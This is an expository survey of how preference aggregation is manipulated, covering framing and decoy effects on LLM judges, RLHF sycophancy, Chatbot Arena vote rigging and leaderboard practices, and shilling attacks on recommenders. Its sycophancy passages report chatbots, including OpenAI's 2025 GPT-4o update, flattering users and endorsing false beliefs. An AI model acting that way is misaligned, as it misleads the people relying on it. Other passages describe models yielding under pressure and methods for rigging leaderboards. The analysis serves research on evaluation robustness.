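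Labeling errors did more harm when they were concentrated on pairs with small gaps. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps, the smaller reward model changed its preference on 40 percent of test pairs, compared with 20 percent when the same number of labels were swapped at random. Framing effects are probably more like the errors on small-gap pairs, since a nearly indifferent labeler is easier to sway.

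### When the labeler is a language model

Replacing people with language models does not remove the problem. Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5 percent of cases, and the others in 4 to 33 percent. The models had an advantage over people because their earlier choice and reasoning were still in the prompt. Without the reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 52 percent, although six models still detected nearly every false claim. Someone who wants to steer a model judge does not need to deceive it, because open disagreement had a much larger effect. When Wu described the choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91 percent of the time.

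Formatting can matter as much as wording. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), models compared answers with the same content, one of which displayed citations. On questions from HotpotQA, a standard question-answering dataset, GPT-5.5 picked the answer with citations 86 percent of the time, while Claude and DeepSeek picked it about half the time. Extra length alone did not explain GPT-5.5's preference.

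Models that make choices for users also respond to wording. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that the average model was more than twice as likely to pick a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure rather than practical use. Part of this effect is sensible, because a person who wants a special treat has given a reason to spend more. A cleaner test of framing in the study changed only the source of the money, from a checking account to a gift card. This raised the premium choice by 36 percent, compared with 248 percent for the special treat.

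Models differ so much in their susceptibility to framing that no single figure is informative. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) found effects of very different sizes across 82 models from 11 families. In the shopping experiments of *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), short persuasive statements shifted models' choices by between almost zero and more than 50 percentage points, compared with an average of about ten points among people.

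### Decoys

The other options on the screen are also part of the frame. In the *decoy effect*, or attraction effect, adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more appealing. The decoy has to be worse than one option in every respect, but worse than its rival in only some. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested this by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters. For a nursing job, the candidates had these years of experience:

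| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 | 6 |
| Competitor | 6 | 3 |
| Decoy | 2 | 5 |

In the prompt, both skills were equally important, so the target and the competitor should be about equally attractive. The decoy is worse than the target at both skills but has more patient-care experience than the competitor. Adding the decoy gives no reason to prefer the target, yet it made both models choose the target more often. This violates Luce's independence and also a weaker condition called *regularity*, which requires only that adding an option never raise the probability of choosing an existing one.

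Valkanova and Yordanov ran the test for six jobs, with the candidates in every possible order. GPT-3.5 showed the decoy effect for all six jobs and GPT-4 for five. For the sixth, mechanical engineer, GPT-4 showed it only when the decoy had the same degree as the target. Warning the models about decoys, with an explanation and an example, made no significant difference on average. An applicant could exploit the effect by sending a second, slightly weaker CV under another name, and an outdated CV left in a database could act as a decoy by accident.

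In the red, green and blue example, green helped red through the Borda count while everyone's opinion of red and blue stayed the same. A decoy, by contrast, changes people's opinions of the options. A slightly worse copy of an answer might therefore help the original both by making labelers like it more and by earning it extra Borda points. Switching to pairwise majority would prevent only the extra points.

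It is less clear how common decoy effects are in newer systems. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that Bösch found them in agents that shop by operating a screen. In the simulations of *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), language models chose a road more often when a worse alternative to it was added. But when Rajput and colleagues tested Jev, adding a label similar to the strongest wrong one took probability from that label, as the paraphrase did. This may be because the added labels were not clearly worse versions of existing ones.

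In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied five models that judge AI-generated images. Each model picked a winner from three good images for a prompt and one worse image. The researchers tried up to fifty worse images, one at a time. In 34 to 46 percent of cases, the winner depended on which worse image was included. With fifty nearly identical versions of a single worse image, the figure was 9 to 18 percent.

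The experiment shows that someone who can test many additions will often find one that changes the result, and that a judge's choice among good images can depend on whether a bad one happens to be present. It is poor evidence that inferior options make similar ones more likely to be chosen. The judges rated the added images below both leading contenders, so they are not decoys in the classic sense, and a single worse image changed the winner about as often as a plain grey square did.

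Showing the judge only two images at a time, in both orders, almost eliminated the effect. Chang and colleagues also had to choose a suitable rule for combining the pairwise results, because an added image can still change the winner if the rule simply counts wins. Their method needs 56 questions for eight images, while a single list needs one. Scoring each option alone would take fewer questions than comparing pairs and would prevent other options from influencing the score, but it loses the benefit of direct comparison. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label, the other labels no longer affected the answer, but accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points.

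### When the person who asks also votes

On a chatbot's own website, the user writes the prompt and may also rate the answer, so one person frames the question and votes on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study one possible consequence. *Sycophancy* here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Let *p* be the probability that the starting model agrees with such a belief, and let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be the averages of e^(βr) over agreeing and correcting answers, where *r* is an answer's score and β the strength of training. Training changes the probability of agreement by

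$$p_\beta-p=\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement becomes more common exactly when *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. If the starting model almost always gives the same kind of answer, p(1 − p) is small, and weak training has little variation to amplify.

Whether agreeing answers score higher depends on who votes. Suppose that 10 percent of the public hold a false belief. When comparing an answer that endorses the belief with one that corrects it, believers choose the endorsement 90 percent of the time and everyone else 20 percent. If the starting model agrees 20 percent of the time and β is 1, training has these effects:

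| Who labels the answers | Votes for agreement | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 27% | 8% |
| The believers who wrote the prompts | 90% | 69% |

The same public, asked about the same two answers, makes the chatbot more truthful in one case and more sycophantic in the other. A different voting rule would not prevent the sycophancy, because the people who would have voted for the correction are not among the voters. The chatbot can even learn to agree with both sides, because people with opposite beliefs write different prompts.

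Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophancy than training on independent labels. Independent labelers may also favor agreement because it seems kinder, which would weaken the contrast in the table.

Their experiments test the other part of the argument, that a higher reward for agreement leads to more of it. For questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. On 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, agreeing replies scored higher on average than correcting ones. Picking the highest-scoring of several samples made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

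Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the scores of agreeing answers by a penalty just large enough to keep agreement at its starting level. In the example with the believers' own votes, the penalty would be 2.2 points. The developer would need to recognize both agreement and false beliefs reliably, which is hardest on the questions where labelers disagree most.

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released system is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. As in the conjecture, the people rating the answers had written the prompts. But because the update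 combined several changes, we can't tell how much of the flattery came from users voting on answers to their own questions.

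## Model leaderboards as a test case

Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do with thumbs-up ratings. The website, which opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena, shows each visitor answers from two unnamed chatbots. The visitor picks the better answer, declares a tie or doesn't vote, and a public leaderboard ranks the chatbots by the combined votes. A high rank is valuable publicity, so developers have a strong reason to try to influence the result. The organizers have published about 1.7 million votes on 129 models, along with code for turning votes into scores. Outsiders can therefore recalculate the rankings with votes added or models removed, which is rarely possible with the private data used to train chatbots.

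### How a vote on one pair moves another

The organizers first used Elo ratings, which change after every vote, and later switched to fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once. A tie counts as one vote for each side. The scores work like those of a reward model but use the chess scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A model with a 17-point lead wins about 52 percent of the time, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64 percent.

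Raw win rates would reward models that happened to meet weak opponents. A joint fit takes the strength of each opponent into account, and it can compare two models that have never met, as long as a chain of other contests connects them. But these chains also let a vote on one pair change the order of two other models. Suppose that four models have the following results:

| Contest | Votes at first | Votes later |
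|---|---|---|
| T against A | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| A against B | 50–50 | 80–50 |
| C against B | 60–40 | 60–40 |

If we set B's score at 1,000, A and T start at 1,000 and C at 1,070. Thirty extra votes for A over B raise A to 1,082. T won half of its contests with A, so the fit must give them equal scores, and T rises to 1,082 too. T now ranks above C although none of the new votes involved either of them, which violates Arrow's independence condition.

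Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, studied how someone could exploit this. They added votes to a copy of the Arena's records, so no false votes reached the real leaderboard. To promote a target model, they voted in every battle, including those without the target, and chose each vote by estimating which outcome would help the target most. Voting for the target only when it appears would affect few battles, because if 129 models appear equally often, each takes part in only about 310 of 20,000. One version of their method makes the estimates from past votes, and another uses only the published scores.

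With 20,000 votes, little more than 1 percent of the total, the target gained this many places:

| Condition | Voting only in the target's battles | Choosing every vote |
|---|---|---|
| All models appear equally often | 5 | 10 |
| The target never appears in a new battle | 0 | 5–6 |
| The voter can't tell which models are competing in half of the battles | 2 | 4–6 |
| Other visitors cast 100,000 votes at the same time | 4 | 8–10 |

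The second row shows the effect of joint fitting most clearly. The chosen votes can lower the models just above the target and raise models that the target previously did well against, which pulls the target up.

The simulations are good evidence about the scoring method, but they make the attack look easier than it would be in practice. Except in the third row, they assume the voter always knows which models are competing. The real website hides the names, limits votes from one address and screens for bots. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, where the researchers had to infer the models' identities, the target gained about five places on average when they had access to past votes and about three when they did not.

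Min and colleagues also tested three defenses. Suspending users who cast the same vote many times in a row removed 80 percent of the gain from the simple strategy, in which the voter abstains whenever the target is absent, but this defense is less useful against someone who varies their votes. A statistical test for unusual voters detected one version of the stronger strategy, but when about a fifth of the votes were ordinary, its detection rate fell to 20 percent and the target kept most of its gain. The version that uses only published scores was hard to detect even without ordinary votes mixed in.

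The third defense discards unlikely votes, regardless of who cast them. Even when it threw out every vote for a model whose past scores gave it less than a 30 percent chance of winning, the target still gained six or seven places. Such a strict filter would also remove honest votes. If visitors prefer the weaker of two models 25 percent of the time, the filter would delete all of those votes and record the stronger model as winning every comparison between them.

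### Private variants, sampling and retirement

A developer can also gain an advantage without any false votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, drew on records of two million battles and followed 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of its models appeared less often than its rivals. They criticize three practices, which affect the election in different ways:

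| Practice | Finding | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Private testing | Meta tested 27 unnamed variants in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4 | The developer can publish the best of many noisy scores |
| Unequal sampling | Some Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while Reka's peaked at 3.3% | Some opponents count for more than others |
| Silent retirement | The Arena almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, but listed only 47 as retired | Some pairs no longer meet |

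A clone-proof voting rule would not remove the advantage a developer gets from private testing, even though the variants of a model may be very similar. A clone changes an election by staying on the list, where it splits the vote or adds to another option's wins. A developer that tests 27 variants and withdraws 26 gains by selection, since the one it keeps is likely to have had good luck. Private variants could also act as clones if their battles affected other models' scores, but outsiders can't check this because the Arena leaves those battles out of its public data.

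Singh and colleagues measured the role of luck by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. If the reported margins of about 21 points are 95 percent intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. The best of 27 equally good variants would then score about 22 points too high by luck alone.

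Real variants also differ in quality. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. Some of that gap probably reflects a difference in quality, and releasing the better version is ordinary product development. The total advantage from private testing is uncertain. Singh and colleagues estimate it by simulation, but they give the gain as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. They also had to infer which company had made each variant, so the number of variants is an estimate too.

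The Arena's organizers disputed the paper when it appeared. They said they had published information about pre-release testing since March 2024, and that it made no sense to show scores for models the public couldn't use. Leaving out those scores is reasonable for someone choosing a chatbot, but readers need to know how many variants the winner was chosen from to judge how far to trust its score. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing the scores of all variants and capping their number, for example at three per developer.

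New votes after release would also reduce the effect of luck. If votes from private testing make up a quarter of a model's total, a 22-point gain from luck shrinks to about six points. But new votes would not remove the advantage of choosing the variant that best suits the Arena's visitors.

Unequal sampling is less clearly a distortion. If a Bradley-Terry model described visitors' preferences exactly, extra battles would make a score more precise without pushing it up or down. The organizers have a good reason to show new models often, because those models' scores are the least certain. Unequal sampling becomes a problem when no single set of scores fits the preferences. A model that does unusually well against Google's and OpenAI's models then benefits when those models appear more often. Choosing how often each model appears gives the organizers the same power over the comparison distribution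 that a developer has in chatbot training. Singh and colleagues document the unequal shares but don't measure how much those shares changed the ranking.

Retiring a model also changes how often each pair of models is compared, but the effect depends on whether the prompts change over time. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, model B beats model D 90 percent of the time on one kind of task and 20 percent on another. If both kinds are equally common, B should win 55 percent of their battles. If D retires while nearly all tasks are of the first kind, B's recorded win rate against D stays near 90 percent, whatever visitors ask later. Retiring D also changed the order of the other models in the simulation. Prompts on the Arena did change, as the share in languages other than English grew from 24 percent in April 2023 to 44 percent in January 2025.

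If the Arena retired enough models, the remaining contests could split the models into groups that no contest links, and no fit could then compare the groups. Singh and colleagues simulate sparse records of this kind but do not show that the Arena's records have split. They also argue that retirement puts open models at a disadvantage. The Arena did retire a moderately larger share of open models (88 to 89 percent) than of proprietary ones (80 percent).

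Frequent appearances bring another benefit, because a developer can collect the prompts that visitors send to its models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30 percent. To see what such data is worth, they trained three versions of a small model with different shares of it. They then compared the answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard, a test built from Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge:

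| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate on Arena prompts without improving results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The model gives answers that the judge prefers, so this is not a manipulation of the vote. But a model's rank may reflect how well its developer knows the Arena's visitors, whose questions may differ from those of other users.

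### Copied prompts are copied voters

About a fifth of the prompts that Cohere received from the Arena were duplicates or near-duplicates. Copying a prompt is different from copying a model, because each prompt acts as a voter. Suppose model X gives the better answer to six prompts out of ten and model Y to the other four. If someone submits one of the prompts that Y answers better three more times, Y wins by seven to six. Independence of clones does not prevent this, because it concerns copied options, and extra votes can change the result under any rule that counts all voters equally.

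In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tested this with 17 language models and 500 prompts from Arena-Hard. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the answers and also came first in the Elo ranking, which may partly reflect a preference for its own answers. The researchers then added exact copies of prompts on which it did badly. After 250 copies, it had dropped well down the Elo ranking, but by then the copies made up a third of all prompts, which would correspond to hundreds of thousands of votes on the live website.

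Whether a rating should ignore such copies depends on where they come from. If one person submits the same prompt 250 times, most people would want it to count once. But if 250 people independently need help with the same kind of spreadsheet, ignoring the repetition discards information about what users want. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of social choice theory, but argue that an open website needs this protection because nobody controls which prompts arrive.

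They also simulated developers who keep releasing whichever new model gets the highest rating. With Elo ratings, the models improved mainly at the skill most common in the initial prompts. With a rating unaffected by repetition, they improved more evenly. The simulation treats skills as independent numbers, so it illustrates an incentive but can't show how real developers respond to it.

### Ratings based on games

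Ratings that ignore exact copies usually come from game theory. The best known is Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced in 2018. It imagines a game in which one player picks a model, the other picks a task, and the first player's payoff is the model's score on that task. The second player tries to keep this payoff low. A model's rating is its average score when tasks come up with the probabilities that the second player would choose in equilibrium. Here is an example with two models:

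| Model | Coding | Writing | Simple average | Average if writing appears twice | Nash averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 40 | **60** | 53 | 56 |
| Y | 50 | 60 | 55 | **57** | 56 |

The second player picks coding 40 percent of the time and writing 60 percent, because any other mix would let a model score more than 56. If the writing task appears twice, the copies split the 60 percent and the ratings stay the same. The method treats tasks as copies when all models get the same scores on both. Nobody therefore has to decide in advance how similar two tasks are, whereas a developer must make that judgment about chatbot answers when weighting them by the space they cover.

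The same logic means that a single nearly impossible task can determine the Nash averaging ratings. Suppose we add a task on which X scores 1 and Y scores 2. The second player now picks that task every time, so the ratings become 1 and 2, and the coding and writing scores no longer affect them. A benchmark designer who wanted Y to win could therefore add one badly broken task instead of copying an existing one.

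Deviation ratings avoid this by changing the game. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses three players, two who each pick a model and one who picks a task. Each model player receives their own model's score minus the other's. The task player receives the size of the gap, and so prefers tasks that separate the models. The broken task separates X from Y by only one point, so the task player gains little by picking it.

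The method relies on a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. A referee draws two models and a task from a joint probability distribution σ, and no player can gain on average by ignoring the referee and always making the same choice. A model's rating is the average change in payoff for a player who always picks it:

$$r(m) = \sum_{a} \sigma(a)\left[G(m, a_{-}) - G(a)\right]$$

Here *a* is a combination drawn by the referee, *a*₋ is the other two players' part of it, and G is the player's payoff. In equilibrium the rating is never above zero. There are usually many equilibria, so the method picks the one that makes the most tempting deviation as unattractive as possible, then does the same for the next most tempting, and so on. An exact copy of a model only adds a deviation with the same payoff as an existing one, so it changes no rating.

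Marris and colleagues applied the method to LiveBench, a test with 18 tasks. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place because each was strong on a different task. They think it is sensible to leave models with different strengths tied. The tie is less helpful to someone who has to choose one model and knows which tasks matter to them, since they could choose directly by using a weighted average of the task scores.

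Liu and colleagues use a similar three-player game, and their ratings kept Gemini 1.5 Pro in first place even after they added 500 hostile copies. Their guarantee covers only exact copies, but they report that near-copies changed the ranking gradually.

### Eight clones among eight agents

In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested copied competitors instead of copied prompts. They simulated eight agents with a known true ranking and noisy scores on 50 tasks. In each of 10,000 rounds, a rating method observed two agents' scores on one task and updated its ranking. The researchers then repeated the experiment with eight clones, each placed directly above or below its original on every task. They measured errors only among the original eight. For five of the methods, the share of pairs in the wrong order, averaged over all rounds, was:

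| Method | Without clones | With eight clones |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Elo, fitted to all results | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Ranked Pairs | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Maximal lotteries | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| Nash averaging | 8.8% | 11.6% |

Ranked Pairs is a clone-proof voting rule that accepts majority verdicts in order, from the largest majority to the smallest, and skips any that would complete a cycle. Ranked Pairs and the other two clone-proof methods at the bottom of the table became less accurate, and all three did worse than Elo with and without clones.

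This doesn't refute the theorems about clones, which assume complete ballots. The number of rounds stayed at 10,000 while the number of pairs grew from 28 to 120, so each pair met about 83 times instead of 357. An agent's average score does not depend on which other agents are present, yet the averages also became less accurate. Having fewer rounds per pair must therefore explain at least some of the errors. It should hurt Ranked Pairs more than Elo, because Ranked Pairs relies on an accurate result for each pair, while Elo combines evidence across pairs.

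The experiment is also a mild test of cloning as an attack. Lanctot and colleagues chose at random which agents to clone, so the clones did not consistently favor any agent, whereas a manipulator would place all eight clones to help a single agent. The results therefore show the disadvantage of using a clone-proof rule when data is scarce, but not how well the rule protects against someone who adds clones on purpose.

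### Benchmarks that combine many tasks

Most benchmarks combine models' results on many tasks, or by several standards, rather than votes from people. *Inherent Trade-offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats each task as a voter that ranks the models, and uses Arrow's theorem to analyze the combined ranking. It finds that the more the tasks disagree about which models are best, the more the combined ranking shifts after changes that should be irrelevant, such as adding a weak model. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because they usually want varied tasks, and a test that keeps repeating one task measures little.

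Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give examples from HELM, a project that has measured 23 language models on the subjects of the MMLU exam. They treat each measure as a voter. On formal logic, three measures rank three models as follows:

| Measure | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 |

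GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each by two measures to one. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. That count makes cycles seem more common than they are, because a subject needs only one cycle among its 1,771 sets of three models to be included. Three random rankings of the 23 models would produce cycles in about 98 of those sets.

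Ranking models by their average place avoids cycles but depends on which models are present. On world history, Claude 3 Opus was third among 15 models, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. When Gordienko and colleagues added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell behind both rivals. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude 3 Opus down a place on speed and left GPT-3.5's place unchanged. Green helped red in the same way under the Borda count. The researchers found similar reversals in 44 subjects.

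Pairwise majority avoids both problems if the measures' rankings meet any one of three conditions. It then gives a consistent ranking, and adding a model can't reverse the order of two others. The first condition is the pattern that rules out cycles among labelers who differ only in how blunt they like answers to be. Here the line might run from small, fast models to large, accurate ones, with each measure favoring a different point on it. The second is that any set of models can be split into two groups such that each measure ranks one whole group above the other. The third concerns the distances between rankings.

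Gordienko and colleagues tested the first condition on 3,486 combinations of models and measures. It held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of them, or 41 percent. A designer can run this check before choosing a rule, which makes the result more useful than a general warning about Arrow's theorem. However, the check covers only the models tested so far, and a new model may not fit on the line. The designer also has to merge the rankings for the 57 subjects into one, which again requires a voting rule.

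A model's accuracy doesn't depend on its rivals, so averaging scores instead of places should avoid the problem, as long as the scores are put on a common scale that doesn't depend on the rivals either. When Lanctot and colleagues used real results from eight agents on 57 Atari games, averaging put 26 percent of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1 percent for Elo. The test favored methods based on rankings, because the researchers had no true ranking and used the one that agreed best with the rankings in the individual games. To make the games comparable, they rescaled each one so that the worst agent's average score was 0 and the best agent's was 100. With that scaling, a new agent with an extreme score in one game would change how much that game counts, and could reverse the order of two others.

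## Recommender systems: groups, ratings and decoys

Recommender systems also average scores, but their scores come from people who may want a particular result. A group recommender picks one item for several people, such as a film for friends to watch together, while collaborative filtering predicts what one person will like from other people's ratings. Only the group recommender has to reconcile conflicting preferences, but users of either can change other people's recommendations by changing their own ratings.

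### Three people choose a film

Suppose Nora, Omar and Pia rate three films from 1 to 10. The table shows the result under four rules. *Least misery* scores each film by its lowest rating, to avoid choosing a film that someone hates.

| Film | Nora | Omar | Pia | Average | Borda points | Lowest rating | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | 10 | 6 | 2 | **6.0** | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Comedy | 7 | 7 | 3 | 5.7 | **4** | 3 | **7** |
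| Documentary | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.3 | 2 | **4** | 4 |

Averaging the ratings selects the horror film because Nora loves it. The Borda count doesn't factor in how much she loves it and selects the comedy, which is nobody's last choice. Least misery selects the documentary, although Nora and Omar both like it least.

Pia would rather see the documentary than either of the other films. If she gives it a 10 and the others a 1, the results change as follows:

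| Film | Average after Pia's lie | Median after Pia's lie |
|---|---|---|
| Horror | 5.7 | 6 |
| Comedy | 5.0 | **7** |
| Documentary | **6.3** | 5 |

The lie gets Pia her favorite under the average, but the comedy still wins under the median. Her honest ratings of the comedy and the horror film were already below their medians, so lowering them further doesn't change those medians.

Nora can still manipulate the median. If she lowers her rating of the comedy from 7 to 1, its median drops to 3 and the horror film wins. The median is fully strategyproof only when the group is choosing a single quantity, such as how blunt a chatbot should be. Least misery is the easiest of these rules to exploit, because a single low rating works as a veto. Nora gets the horror film by rating both other films 1.

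### Gym music and hotel saunas

People have used this veto in a working system. *More Than the Sum of Its Members* (Jameson, 2004) describes MusicFX, which chose the music in a fitness center from the preferences of whoever was exercising. Members rated 91 genres on a five-point scale that started at "I hate this music". An early version dropped any genre that someone present hated, and some members forced an immediate change of channel by switching their rating of the current genre to "hate". The report is anecdotal and gives no count, but it is more direct evidence of strategic misreporting than researchers have for chatbot labelers. Gym members also had a better opportunity to misreport than labelers do, because they knew what was playing and could hear at once whether a false rating had worked.

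Jameson's own prototype, the Travel Decision Forum, helped friends plan a vacation when they couldn't meet. It asked each person how much they wanted features such as a sauna or tennis courts, then proposed a joint answer for each feature rather than choosing a hotel. In one of Jameson's examples, Claudia doesn't care about saunas, but her two friends want one. She might claim to dislike saunas to keep the group from giving up something she wants in exchange for one. Suppose the scale runs from −2 to 2 and her friends answer 1 and 2. If Claudia changes her honest 0 to −2, the average falls from 1 to 0.33, but the median stays at 1.

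The median suits this task better than it suits film night, because each feature is a single quantity. But here too it doesn't reflect strong feelings, such as one member's strong dislike of beauty farms, which had no effect on one of the prototype's proposals. Jameson also tried rules that a computer had designed to be strategyproof and as good as possible for the group on average. Without extra constraints, these rules often treated members unequally or involved chance, and they sometimes proposed a value higher or lower than anyone had asked for. Adding constraints helped, but people still found the rules harder to understand than the median.

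Jameson showed 22 students a screenshot of the system and asked how they would fill it in. Very few were inclined to misreport their preferences, and few suspected their friends of it, but most said they would worry about manipulation in a group with less trust. When students saw another person's answers, they moved their own closer to make agreement easier. This suggests that friends may distort their ballots more by accommodating each other than by trying to manipulate the result, but the survey was small and concerned an imaginary trip, so it is weak evidence of what people do when planning a real vacation.

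*Widening the Role of Group Recommender Systems with CAJO* (2025) observes that researchers have treated how to combine preferences as the core problem of group recommendation for more than twenty years, although no choice can make all members equally happy. It also notes that group recommenders have seen little commercial use compared with individual ones. Most people who influence someone else's recommendations therefore do so through collaborative filtering.

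### Other people's ratings as evidence

The simplest form of collaborative filtering finds people whose past ratings resemble a user's and recommends what they liked. Suppose that Tess has seen film M but not X or Y:

| Person | M | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tess | 5 | ? | ? |
| Uma | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Vic | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Uma agrees with Tess about M, so the system recommends X. If Uma had given M a 1 and Vic had given it a 5, the system would have followed Vic and recommended Y, even though nobody's opinion of X and Y had changed.

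This violates Arrow's independence, but the violation is useful here because it lets the system learn from M whose taste resembles Tess's. Independence is therefore the condition in Arrow's theorem that a designer of such a system can most reasonably give up. It would be much harder to defend a system that ranked Y above X for Tess when everyone who had seen both preferred X.

Researchers have used the axioms of social choice to study collaborative filtering since at least 2000, when Pennock, Horvitz and Giles published an analysis of its foundations. *Trust-based recommendation systems* takes the same approach to networks in which people state whom they trust. It lists five properties that a recommendation system for such a network should have and proves that no system can have all five.

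### Fake profiles

Giving up independence has a price, because ratings of M now affect who gets to influence Tess. Someone who wants to promote Y can create an account, give M a 5 to look like Tess, and then give Y a 5. Researchers call this a *shilling attack*. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, list its traditional varieties, which differ mainly in how the fake account rates the items it isn't trying to promote:

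| Attack | Ratings of other items |
|---|---|
| Random | Scattered around the average of all ratings |
| Average | Close to each item's own average |
| Bandwagon | High for very popular items |
| Segment | High for items that a chosen audience likes |

The last three make the account resemble more of the real users, or the users who matter most to the attacker. The same method can also harm a rival item if the fake accounts give it low ratings.

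The attack has much more effect on items with few honest ratings. Suppose a system averages ratings on a five-point scale, and a film's honest ratings average 3. Ten fake fives raise the average to 3.67 if the film has 20 honest ratings, but only to 3.01 if it has 2,000. New and obscure items are therefore the easiest to promote, and the recommender also has the least other evidence about them.

### Fans who reorder their playlists

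Users can run a campaign with their real accounts instead of fake ones. Streaming services train models on users' playlists to predict which songs should come next. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) studied how fans could promote a new song by adding it to their own playlists. The fans may make only one change to each playlist, inserting the song, but they coordinate where to put it.

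In one strategy, fans place the new song directly before the most popular song in the playlist. Many playlists lead up to that song in similar ways, so the fans' efforts add up in one part of the model. In the other strategy, they place it directly after the rarest song. Nearly half of the songs in the data appear in only one playlist, so a model has little evidence about what should follow them. This is like voting in an election with very few voters, where one ballot can decide the result.

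Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measure success by *amplification*:

$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{increase in the share of test playlists that get the song recommended}}{\text{share of training playlists that the fans changed}}$$

An amplification of 1 means the song is recommended in proportion to the fans' numbers. With only 60 playlists, the fans achieved an amplification of up to 25, about 40 times that of an average song that appeared equally often in the training data. Since the dataset has a million playlists, an amplification of 25 put the song in the recommendations for roughly 0.15 percent of test playlists. Putting the song at the same position in every playlist was largely ineffective, so the gain came from coordination and not just from adding the song.

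These results come from an offline experiment, so no listener received the changed recommendations, and a real service might have filters that the experiment left out. The researchers took a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed and trained it on Spotify playlists. Using this model still makes the evidence stronger than results from a toy system would be.

Whether this counts as manipulation is debatable. The fans do want people to hear the song, and they leave the rest of their playlists alone. In the data, 10 percent of artists received 80 percent of the recommendations, so a new artist has few other ways to be heard. The harm to others also seems small. Even when the fans controlled more than 3 percent of playlists, fewer than 15 percent of the song's recommendations displaced a relevant one, and no particular rival artist lost heavily. But a record company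 could use the same strategy if it controlled enough playlists, and the model could not distinguish its playlists from those of fans.

### Decoys in a list of products

Sellers can't usually rate their own products honestly, but they can often decide what appears next to them. *Consumer Decision Making and Configuration Systems*, a set of teaching slides, gives an example with data plans:

| Plan | Price per month | Download limit |
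|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 GB |
| B | 15 | 5 GB |
| D | 50 | 12 GB |

Plan D costs much more than A and offers only slightly more data. Few people will choose it, but it makes A look like a sensible compromise. This *compromise effect* differs from the decoy effect seen in language models that judged job candidates, because D is better than A in one respect. In a 2011 study with real financial products, Teppan and Felfernig found that shoppers also showed the compromise effect.

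A field experiment covering more than 140,000 searches on a flight-comparison site found less support for the decoy effect. The site normally recommended the cheapest and the fastest itineraries. In the experiment, it sometimes added a decoy, a third itinerary that was clearly worse than one of these two but not the other. In general, the decoy did not lead more visitors to book or move them towards the itinerary it was meant to help.

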